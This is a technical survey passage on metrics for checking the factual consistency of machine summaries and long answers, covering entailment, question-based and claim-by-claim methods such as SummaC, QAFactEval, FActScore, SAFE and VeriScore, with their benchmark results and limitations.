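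Researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE is poor at finding errors because a false sentence can share most of its words with a true one. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, give the example of "I am writing my paper in Vancouver", which means the opposite once the word "not" is added but otherwise stays the same. Researchers developed two kinds of metric that look for errors directly. Entailment metrics estimate whether the source implies each sentence of the summary. Question-based metrics generate questions from the summary and check whether the source and the summary give the same answers.

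### A table of entailment scores

The first attempts to check summaries with entailment models failed. An off-the-shelf model told consistent summaries from inconsistent ones with 52 per cent accuracy, barely better than chance. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), who report this figure in *SummaC*, attribute the failure to the length of the input, since entailment datasets consist mostly of sentence pairs. In their example, a model that reads a four-sentence article and its three-sentence summary whole gives a probability of 0.91 that the article implies the summary, even though the summary's last sentence is unsupported. They instead ran the model on every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence.

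| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of their metric, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest score in each column and averages the results:

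score = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

Taking the maximum makes sense if one source sentence is enough to support a claim. The average is harder to defend because it can hide an unsupported sentence. If nine sentences of a ten-sentence summary score 0.98 and the tenth scores 0.04, the summary gets 0.89, although the benchmark counts it as inconsistent. Taking the lowest score would match the label better, but then one mistake by the entailment model would give a correct summary a low score.

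The maximum also depends on a single score, which is more likely to be a fluke when the source has more passages. A second version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses every score in the column. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns these counts into one number. Laban and colleagues tested both versions on the SummaC benchmark, which combines six datasets of labelled summaries. They used balanced accuracy because the share of consistent summaries ranges from about 6 to 91 per cent across the datasets. SummaC-Conv reached 74.4 per cent and SummaC-ZS reached 72.1 per cent.

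The advantage of the trained layer seems fragile. Fabbri and colleagues repeated the comparison with small corrections to the benchmark and got 74.3 and 72.8 per cent. The plain maximum and average reached 75.7 per cent, higher than both, when used with an entailment model trained only on MNLI (a standard collection of sentence pairs).

### How much text to compare at once

Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the source passages. The figures below are for SummaC-ZS, which compared each passage with one summary sentence at a time.

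| Source passage | Model trained on MNLI | Model trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting the article raised the score of the model trained on MNLI alone by about 13 percentage points. The model also trained on VitaminC's pairs of near-identical evidence did slightly better on whole articles. Laban and colleagues recommend single sentences, but the table suggests that the right size depends on the entailment model.

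Average scores hide a problem with small passages. If a summary sentence combines facts from two places in the article, no single source sentence implies it. The problem is worst when the passage is smaller than the claim. When Laban and colleagues compared single source sentences with the whole summary, the MNLI model's accuracy fell to 58.7 per cent. Large passages also cause problems. In pilot tests, entailment models failed on articles of 50 sentences or more. A novel of 100,000 words has several thousand sentences, and some claims about it depend on many of them.

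### FactCC's artificial errors

Laban and colleagues trained SummaC-Conv on data from FactCC, an earlier verifier designed to work without human labels. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) describes how a program created FactCC's training data by altering sentences from news articles. The program makes incorrect claims by negating a sentence or swapping a name, number or pronoun, as when "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". It makes correct claims by translating a sentence into a language such as French or German and back into English. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) explains the translation method step by step.

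The resulting classifier learned to find errors of this kind. In Laban and colleagues' tests, it scored 75.9 per cent on FactCC's own test set but only 57.6 per cent on a set of XSum summaries. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that simple artificial errors do not resemble the ones summarisers make on XSum, and that training on detailed human annotations worked better. FEVER's mutations had a similar weakness, since errors made by rule, such as naming a football club as a coach, differ from those summarisers tend to make.

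### Turning the summary into questions

An entailment score applies to a whole sentence, so it does not show which part is wrong. Question-based metrics check smaller pieces. In Wang and colleagues' QAGS metric, a program picks out names and noun phrases from the summary, and a language model writes questions whose answers are those phrases. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the word overlap between the two answers, averaged over all the questions.

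In one example, a summary of a rugby match credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. For the question "Who scored their first try of the season?" the summary gives "Kevin Sinfield" and the article gives "Joel Moon". Comparing the answers makes it easy to see that the summariser credited Sinfield with Moon's try.

On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS scores correlated with human judgments at 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement), against 0.30 for the best older metric. On XSum the correlation was only 0.17. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) proposed a similar metric in *FEQA* the same year, and found that summaries sharing fewer words with the source are more likely to be unfaithful. Metrics that rely on matching words are therefore least reliable on the summaries most likely to contain errors.

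*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) also generates questions from the article and tests whether the summary can answer them, which measures how much of the article the summary covers. This is useful for rating a summary overall, but it makes the score a weaker check for errors. On SummEval, a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries with expert ratings, scores based only on questions from the summary had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings for consistency. Adding questions from the article lowered the correlation to 0.42.

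### QAFactEval step by step

Fabbri and colleagues compared alternatives for each part of these metrics and combined the best into QAFactEval. The steps below return to their basketball example, in which the source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited," and the summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks."

1. A parser selects the noun phrases in the summary as answers. One of them is "the Bucks".
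2. A language model reads the summary and writes a question with that answer, "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. A question-answering model tries the question on the summary. If it finds no answer, or one too different from "the Bucks", the metric discards the question as faulty.
4. The question-answering model reads the source and answers "the Rockets".
5. Another model, trained on people's ratings of answers, compares "the Rockets" with "the Bucks" and gives a score of 0.20.
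6. If the source does not answer the question at all, the score is zero, whatever answer the model would have guessed.

The final score is the average over all remaining questions. The entailment method also correctly gives this summary a low score, 0.08, but only the question shows that the summary names the wrong opponent.

The zero score matters for the other noun phrase, "the Knicks". A natural question for it would be "Who beat the Bucks?", but nobody did in this source. A model forced to answer might well give "the Knicks", which matches the summary perfectly, so the false claim would receive the maximum score.

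### Which parts mattered

Fabbri and colleagues changed one part at a time and measured balanced accuracy on the validation data of the SummaC benchmark.

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full QAFactEval | 77.5% |
| Asks only about named entities | 66.4% |
| Smaller question writer (T5-base) | 67.0% |
| Other question-answering models | 75.7–77.4% |
| Accepts only identical answers | 68.4% |
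| Compares answers by word overlap | 71.7% |
| Checks only whether the source answers the question | 73.3% |
| No filtering of questions | 73.8% |
| No zero score for unanswerable questions | 72.1% |
| Neither filtering nor zero score | 67.4% |

Asking only about named entities hurt performance most, probably because a summary yields about three of them, compared with more than ten noun phrases. Comparing answers by word overlap, as QAGS and QuestEval do, worked less well than checking only whether the source contained an answer.

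The best question-generation model was less fluent than at least one other. It generated "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", which is clumsy but keeps most of the summary's wording, and the answering model returned the right phrase, "Townsend's call-up". A more fluent model generated "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the answer was "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored only 0.30 although the summary was correct.

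The choice of answering model made little difference. However, every version used the same model to decide whether a question was answerable, so the experiment does not show how much using a weaker model for that decision would hurt the results.

On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8 per cent and QuestEval 68.2. The gap is 9.6 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative improvement of "14%". QAFactEval had a much smaller lead, 2.1 points, over the best entailment metric, which scored 75.7 per cent. It beat that metric on every one of the six datasets except FactCC's test set, where the entailment metric scored 89.8 and QAFactEval 84.1.

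Combining QAFactEval with SummaC-Conv raised the result to 78.3 per cent with training on FactCC's artificial errors, and to 79.5 per cent with training on human labels. Only the version trained on human labels beat earlier work by a statistically significant margin. Retraining either metric alone on the same labels did not help, so the two seem to catch partly different errors. The gain required separate training for each dataset, which limits the method's use on new kinds of text.

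### Faulty questions and wrong verbs

Because this method has many steps, it can fail in many ways. Wang and colleagues inspected 400 questions that QAGS generated for XSum summaries. About 9 per cent made no sense, and the model answered 32.5 per cent wrongly from the article. In another 8 per cent, both answers were right but shared too few words for QAGS to match them. For a question about where archaeologists found some mummified birds, for example, the answers were "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt".

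QAFactEval's filter removes many of the senseless questions, and its trained comparison can recognise answers that are worded differently. Wrong answers from the source are harder to prevent. One article reports that the band Twisted Sister will play two shows, and its summary correctly states, "The band will perform two shows." The model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so this true claim scored zero. If forced to answer, the model would have output "Twisted Sister" and the claim would have scored 0.80. Scoring unanswerable questions as zero catches false claims but also penalises some true ones, though it raised accuracy by about five points overall.

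These steps also take time. Laban and colleagues found that, on the same hardware, QuestEval processed 23 articles a minute and FEQA 34, while each version of SummaC processed more than 430.

A more basic worry is that the questions are all about noun phrases, while a claim can be wrong in its verb. If the summary had said "The Knicks lost to the Rockets," the question "Who did the Knicks lose to?" would have no answer in the source. A model that answers anyway would give "the Rockets", and the summary would get a perfect score. The method can catch this error only by judging whether the source answers the question.

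*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on how often this happens. Its benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine datasets of labelled summaries, and some of the datasets also record the type of error. The table shows the share of erroneous summaries that QAFactEval detected.

| Error in the summary | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase that misrepresents the source | 56% | 67% |
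| Predicate that misrepresents the source | 52% | 75% |
| Noun phrase not found in the source | 79% | 55% |
| Predicate not found in the source | 64% | 70% |

A predicate here is roughly the verb and what goes with it. QAFactEval was worse at predicates on CNN/DailyMail, as the objection predicts, but better at them on XSum. The objection is sound in principle, but these results do not show a consistent weakness on verbs. They also do not count false alarms, and about nine in ten of the summaries came from older models.

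### Newer summarisers and tuned thresholds

Tang and colleagues also grouped the summaries by the age of the model that generated them. The oldest models predate transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The newest models are BART, PEGASUS and T5, the strongest summarisers of their kind around 2020.

| Summarisers | QAFactEval, CNN/DailyMail | SummaC-Conv, CNN/DailyMail | QAFactEval, XSum | SummaC-Conv, XSum |
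|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before transformers | 80.3% | 78.9% | 60.5% | 67.5% |
| Early transformers | 69.1% | 69.8% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| BART, PEGASUS, T5 | 61.6% | 70.3% | 65.9% | 67.0% |

On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval was almost 19 points less accurate on summaries from the newest summarisation models than on those from the oldest. The oldest models wrote 70 per cent of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in the test data, and their mistakes are often obvious, so an average over all summaries overstates the metrics' accuracy on newer output. Accuracy did not decline in this way on XSum, but it was already low on the oldest models' summaries.

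Part of the fall may come from how researchers chose thresholds. These metrics give each summary a score, and the summary passes if its score is high enough. Laban et al. and Fabbri et al. chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled summaries from that dataset. They did this for every metric, so the comparison between metrics is reasonably fair. But a person with a new kind of document has no labels for choosing a threshold, and the right threshold varies. For every metric that Tang et al. tested, the average threshold was higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum.

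With one threshold per metric on the newest summarisers, QAFactEval scored 67.8 per cent on CNN/DailyMail, about six points more than with separately tuned thresholds, perhaps because those were tuned on too few examples. QuestEval, which had been far behind on the SummaC benchmark, scored 70.2 per cent, though its lead over QAFactEval is within the margin of error. The ranking of these metrics is therefore less certain than the SummaC averages suggest.

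In the same setting, four early methods that prompted ChatGPT for a verdict or a rating did not solve the problem, scoring between 52 and 57 per cent on CNN/DailyMail. AggreFact contains no summaries written by large language models like ChatGPT, and Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which existing metrics could not reliably detect errors in GPT-3's summaries.

### What replaced these metrics

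Later work mostly splits the text into short claims and has a language model judge each one, or asks a strong model to rate the whole summary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) do both in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which compares human summaries with those of five recent models. They use four claim-splitting metrics, including FActScore. Small dedicated verifiers such as MiniCheck, released with the newer LLM-AggreFact benchmark, also judge statements directly. A statement keeps its verb, so a verifier can detect that the Knicks won instead of losing without needing a question about the result.

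Many of the newer metrics also check claims against outside knowledge, so they test factuality rather than faithfulness to the source. This can reverse a result. Human summaries scored higher on average than the models' summaries when outside knowledge counted, but human summaries of scientific papers fell below the models' average when Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source. They attribute this to human writers more often adding correct background that the paper does not contain.

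Questions are still used to check summaries of longer documents. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model for every step, including choosing what to ask. The model writes four to ten questions about the summary, including "how" and "why" questions that go beyond names and noun phrases, and answers them from the source. Answers that are too dissimilar score zero. A separate set of questions, written from the source, measures coverage.

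Nguyen and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with human ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For consistency on SummEval's news summaries, LongSumEval scored 0.68 with the larger of its two models, and QuestEval scored 0.57. On scientific papers, the scores were 0.49 for LongSumEval and 0.27 for QuestEval. On government reports, LongSumEval scored between 0.03 and 0.27 depending on how it compared answers, and none of these results was statistically significant. QuestEval scored −0.18 on the same reports. Nguyen and colleagues did not test QAFactEval, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over QuestEval comes from the language model and how much from QuestEval's known weaknesses.

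The tests on papers and reports used only 17 documents each. Nguyen and colleagues give the documents' average length as about 27,000 words, but they also list XSum's one-sentence summaries at 105 words, so both figures are probably character counts. In that case, the documents average around 4,500 words, about a twentieth of the length of a typical novel.

LongSumEval generates at most ten questions, which could be too few for longer summaries because an error that no question covers does not affect the score. QAFactEval generates questions about every noun phrase, so the number of questions grows with the summary. Human evaluators found that 98 per cent of LongSumEval's questions were answerable from the text, but only 60 per cent of its question sets covered all the key points.

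LongSumEval also passes its failed questions back to a language model as instructions for revising the summary. Among summaries with low consistency scores, revision raised the average by 28 to 47 per cent, depending on the dataset. These summaries were selected and rescored with the same metric, so some of the gain may come from chance or from adaptation to the metric. When the model revised all the summaries of scientific papers, their average consistency score fell by 6 per cent.

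*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses questions to evaluate summaries of whole books, but measures only coverage. Miyazato and colleagues divided 30 out-of-copyright books into passages of 1,200 characters. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, extracted characters, events and the relations between them from each passage and rated each relation's importance. A program merged these into a graph for the whole book, adding up the ratings of relations that recurred. GPT-4o-mini then wrote questions and answers about the most important relations. For each of 14 genres, such as romance or mystery, Miyazato and colleagues kept the five most relevant questions and tested whether a model could answer them from a summary written for that genre.

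This avoids rereading the book for every summary, and the graph can connect scenes that are far apart. But the reference answers are only as good as GPT-4o-mini's reading of each passage, and the model that answers the questions may use what it learned about a famous book in training instead of relying on the summary. The questions all come from the book, so a summary could include a murder that never happens in it without a lower score if no question concerned it.

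Miyazato and colleagues scored the answers by word overlap with the reference answers. For books under 20,000 words, a method that summarises every passage and merges the results scored 25.7, against 22.1 for one that summarises only passages retrieved for the genre. For books over 200,000 words, the scores were 20.5 and 20.6. Every summary was limited to 300 tokens, so the lower scores on long books may simply reflect how much each summary had to leave out. Miyazato and colleagues have not compared the scores with human judgments.

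## FActScore and the scoring of long answers fact by fact

On the benchmarks for QAFactEval and SummaC, one error fails a whole summary. That rule is little use for longer texts, which are likely to contain an error somewhere. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied in 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40 per cent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Under the one-error rule, a biography that is two-thirds right and one that is a tenth right both score zero. Some researchers added a label for partial support, but people can easily disagree about where it applies.

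FActScore instead splits an answer into short statements and gives credit for each one that the source supports. Min and colleagues call these statements "atomic facts", but many of them are false, so this report calls them atomic claims.

### The formula and its assumptions

For a single answer, the score is a simple fraction:

f(answer) = supported atomic claims / all atomic claims

A model's FActScore is the mean of f over all the prompts that it answers. Prompts that it declines to answer do not count. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

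1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
2. Every claim matters equally.
3. The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia because these come fairly close to meeting its assumptions, whereas a novel with an unreliable narrator would not.

A sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia in the FActScore data shows how the scoring works. It credits her with roles in several television programmes, names three of them, and spells out the abbreviated title of the first. The table paraphrases the eight claims that the sentence yields.

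| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on television in several programmes | supported |
| One of these was *ASAP* | supported |
| The letters are short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | supported |
| Garcia was in *Annika PINTAsera* | not supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
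| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | irrelevant |

If this sentence were the whole biography, it would score 4/8, or 50 per cent. Annotators label a claim "irrelevant" if it only elaborates on an unsupported claim or has nothing to do with the person. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they count as failures. Without them, the score would be 4/6, or 67 per cent. Every claim has equal weight, including the half of the supported claims that are about a television programme and not about Garcia.

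### Biographies of 183 people

Min and colleagues drew 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, across five levels of fame and four regions. They asked InstructGPT (an older OpenAI model), ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each. InstructGPT first split the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the results, splitting claims further in 18 per cent of cases and merging them in 34 per cent. A second group of freelancers, who had named fact-checking as their expertise, labelled each claim using only the English Wikipedia.

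The labelling cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96 per cent of the claims from InstructGPT, 90 per cent of those from ChatGPT and 88 per cent of those from PerplexityAI. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Min and colleagues attribute about 70 per cent of the disagreements to debatable claims, which contradicts their first assumption. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, but metal detectors had existed for decades when he patented one in 1931.

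| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score without irrelevant claims (approximate) | 49% | 65% | 85% |
| Score if a refusal counts as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

The last two rows follow from the published share of each label. All three systems are long out of date, but the differences between the rows are still instructive. PerplexityAI could search the web and could have copied a correct Wikipedia article, yet it scored only 71.5 per cent. Much of the shortfall comes from irrelevant claims. About a quarter of its biographies included material unrelated to the person, often copied from search results. Citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0 per cent of the supported sentences and 37.6 per cent of the unsupported sentences had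 one.

Scores fell sharply for less famous people. ChatGPT's fell from 80 per cent for the best-known group to 16 per cent for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's fell by half despite its access to search. All three systems were also less accurate towards the end of a biography. One likely reason is that biographies open with nationality and profession, which appear often in training data. Another is that early errors lead to later ones. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, describe a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a life to match. When they asked it about the profession alone, in a separate session, its answers were inconsistent. FActScore counts each invented claim as a separate error, although they all follow from one mistake.

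An unsupported claim may also be true but missing from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three.

### What "less than 2% error" measures

To avoid the cost of annotators, Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. InstructGPT splits the biography, and a search component retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page for each claim. A language model then reads the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". They compared this with three variants:

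- The model sees no passages and answers from memory.
- A different model hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates how probable it is, given Wikipedia text. The claim passes if the average probability is high enough.
- A claim passes only if both the retrieval method and the hidden-token method accept it.

The paper's abstract reports an error rate below 2 per cent for the estimator. This is the gap between the average scores that the estimator and people give a system, not the share of claims the estimator gets wrong. A verifier that wrongly approves ten claims in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others has an error rate of zero by this definition. The table compares the gap with F1 for finding unsupported claims, which depends on individual verdicts.

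| Verifier | Gap in average score (InstructGPT / ChatGPT / PerplexityAI) | F1 on unsupported claims (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 7.5 / 8.3 / 21.5 | 52 / 45 / 26 |
| Small LLaMA model, retrieval and hidden tokens | 1.4 / 0.4 / 9.9 | 83 / 71 / 53 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 5.1 / 6.8 / 0.8 | 88 / 80 / 66 |

Random verdicts come within nine points of the true score for two of the systems because those scores are near 50 per cent. ChatGPT judges individual claims better than the LLaMA version, but its mistakes are mostly approvals of unsupported claims, so they inflate the estimated score. The LLaMA version makes more mistakes on the biographies written by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but they largely cancel out.

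No single estimator keeps its error below 2 points for all three systems. The figure in the abstract depends on using one estimator for PerplexityAI and another for the other two systems, a choice that someone testing a new model could not make without human labels. Min and colleagues recommend running both estimators. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a reader who wants to know which sentences to distrust needs accurate verdicts on individual claims.

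The errors are also relevant to verification against longer sources. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by the ChatGPT version and found that the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence in 70 per cent of them. To establish that an actor did not appear in a film, a verifier may have to read the actor's whole page rather than just five passages.

FActScore also tested a question-based check like those used for summaries. For the true claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model asked what Oboh's job was and got the answer "Vice President", which is also true but does not match "architect". On InstructGPT's biographies, this method had an F1 of 65, compared with 79 for asking "True or False?" directly.

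Min and colleagues used the estimator to score 6,500 biographies from 12 models and from human writers, which they say would have cost $26,000 to annotate by hand. The estimator's ChatGPT and LLaMA versions gave scores that correlated at 0.99 across these 13 sources.

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaces the commercial models with open ones, using Olmo to split the text into claims and Gemma to check them. Its scores for ten models correlate with the originals at above 0.99 but are much lower. GPT-4 gets 50.1 per cent, compared with 73.1 and 59.9 from the two original estimators. When Gemma checked claims that people had split, its average scores were within about six points of the human scores, and above them for two of the three systems, so most of the drop probably comes from how Olmo splits sentences. A FActScore is hard to interpret without knowing which models split the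 text and checked the claims.

### Higher scores for saying less

FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by leaving things out. Suppose a model writes two biographies of 20 claims each, and 16 claims are supported in the one about a famous person but only two in the one about an obscure person. Its score is the mean of 80 and 10 per cent, which is 45 per cent. If it declines to write the second biography, its score rises to 80 per cent, even though the model itself has not changed. A model can also raise its score within a single answer by including only its highest-confidence claims.

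A model can be right to decline to answer, so a refusal should not necessarily count as zero. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 refused less often and made 61 claims per biography, against 37 for ChatGPT.

A long answer can be accurate but still incomplete. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but not how she regained her place in it.

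### SAFE, LongFact and a term for recall

In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies. Their benchmark, LongFact, contains thousands of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. Their verifier, SAFE, uses FActScore's prompt to split an answer into claims, rewrites each claim to remove vague references such as pronouns, and discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google for each remaining claim and checks whether the results support it.

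They also added recall to the score. Recall depends on *K*, the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete.

precision = supported claims / all claims

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The table shows three hypothetical answers to a biography request, with K set to 20.

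| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| One safe sentence | 2 | 2 | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Full biography plus 20 true but irrelevant claims | 40 | 32 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |

The recall term removes the advantage of saying little, but it rewards padding. SAFE's relevance check is meant to discard the extra claims in the last row.

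Wei and colleagues described the rating performance of their system, SAFE, as "superhuman". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that in a sample of 100 claims on which SAFE and the human raters disagreed, SAFE was right in 76. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not than a real fact-checker. VentureBeat agreed, adding that a true test would compare SAFE with expert fact-checkers.

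The comparison used the FActScore biographies. Their annotators had named fact-checking as their expertise, passed a two-hour qualification test and earned $15 to $25 an hour, so Marcus's description seems somewhat harsh. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the annotators had to judge by Wikipedia alone, while SAFE could search the whole web. Some of their "errors" may have been correct judgments about whether Wikipedia supported a fact.

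Searching the web introduces its own errors. SAFE reads only the short snippets that Google shows under each link. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive snippets led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had been nominated for 50 Academy Awards. The paper also presents another verifier, which agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did.

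### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

SAFE's splitting works poorly on text that mixes facts with advice, opinion or anecdote. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE extracted claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". It also divided one sentence about Napoleon's Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place". Each of these claims counts as much toward the score as a substantial fact.

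VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as claims that describe a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation are needed to identify it. The extraction model receives each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and checks it against up to ten results.

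Three annotators compared lists of claims extracted by SAFE and VeriScore, and preferred VeriScore's in 93 per cent of 360 judgments. The test was somewhat biased towards VeriScore, because Song and colleagues asked for the list with the least unverifiable content and, to save money, left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the bad claims. They also argue that the check often discards good claims. A second test is more convincing because it does not depend on SAFE. In it, VeriScore extracted 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence from biographies and only 0.03 from short stories.

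Song and colleagues also had people label 320 claims against their search results.

| Label | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 55% |
| Contradicted | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 42.2% |

They then merged the last two labels into "unsupported", as many other benchmarks do. Only about one in 16 unsupported claims was known to conflict with the evidence. The search results didn't settle the rest, and some of these are surely true.

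The inconclusive claims tend to be complex. For one of Song and colleagues' examples, "Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era," no search result mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers. Some claims cannot be split without losing their point. A verifier could confirm that Chuck Norris won a 1968 championship and that he has a reputation as a martial artist, but not that the victory *solidified* the reputation. Others, such as a claim that Germany is keeping its competitive edge, summarise so much that verifying them would take evidence from many documents. Claims about a book's plot or themes are often hard to verify for the same reasons.

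In tests of 16 models, GPT-4o had the highest average VeriScore, 66.5. The results also show that recall strongly affects F1@K. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and a later one 43.5, a drop Song and colleagues attribute to shorter answers, which went from about 16 sentences to fewer than nine. Whether a longer answer is better depends on the question.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 in place of the original models. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, but *Only Say What You Know* sets it to the median number of *supported* claims, so the two papers' F1@K scores are not directly comparable. The median number of supported claims is usually smaller, which makes full recall easier to reach.

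### Faster checking: VeriFastScore and FaStfact

Checking a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims one claim at a time takes about 100 seconds, because it requires 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to do the extraction and verification together. The method runs a search for each sentence of the answer and joins the results into about 4,000 tokens of evidence. The model then lists every claim with a verdict in one pass. Overall, this is 6.6 times faster than checking claims one at a time.

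VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's output, so at best it reproduces VeriScore's judgments, including the mistakes. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for whole models. Like FActScore's estimator, it is more reliable for averages than for individual claims. It gave the same verdict on 66 per cent of VeriScore's claims and a different one on 18 per cent, and it missed 15 per cent.

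Rajendhran and colleagues also changed the formula so that recall counts all claims, including unsupported ones. The full biography in the table above, with 12 of its 20 claims supported, would have a recall of 100 per cent and a score of 0.75 instead of 0.60. A model could therefore raise its recall by making up claims, though this would lower its precision.

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, tried to improve both speed and accuracy. They examined one answer that SAFE had split into 57 claims and judged 39 cases faulty, many of them redundant or too vague to check. FaStfact makes three main changes:

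- It extracts claims from long stretches of text, up to the whole answer, which reduces repetition.
- The extracting model gives its own verdict on each claim. If it is confident enough, FaStfact accepts the verdict without a search.
- For the other claims, it downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, and selects the relevant parts. The usual search snippet has about 24 words.

Skipping the search saves time on well-known facts, but the verdict then depends on what the model learned in training. That may be acceptable for testing factuality but not faithfulness.

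Wan and colleagues criticise F1@K because it does not penalise excessive length and because K depends on which models are being compared. Their replacement uses K′, the number of claims that human annotators find in the answer itself.

recall = 2 / (1 + e^(γ × |supported claims − K′|))

Recall is 1 when the number of supported claims equals K′, and it falls as that number moves away from K′ in either direction. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls.

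This reintroduces the original problem. An answer with one true claim has a K′ of 1, so its precision, recall and score are all 1. An answer with 200 true but trivial claims can also score 1. The formula penalises a pipeline for extracting too many or too few claims, so it is useful for comparing pipelines with human annotators, but it is a poor measure of whether an answer covers enough.

Wan and colleagues made that comparison on 400 annotated answers.

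| Method | Average F1@K′ | Difference from annotators' number of claims | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.792 | – | – |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 3.4 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 7.3 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 14.3 | 49,622 |

FaStfact is clearly cheaper, but its near-perfect average combines larger errors that partly cancel out. It scored the biographies at 0.677, compared with a human score of 0.522, and a set of essays and open-ended questions at 0.774, compared with 0.889. Wan and colleagues report how many claims the annotators removed, added and revised, which suggests that they worked by correcting FaStfact's own list. If so, the reference counts would naturally be close to FaStfact's.

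*ElementCheck* (2026) still uses SAFE, VeriScore, VeriFastScore and FaStfact as baselines. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to group the claims in an answer, decide when to search, and reuse evidence it has already found.

### Training models to raise the score

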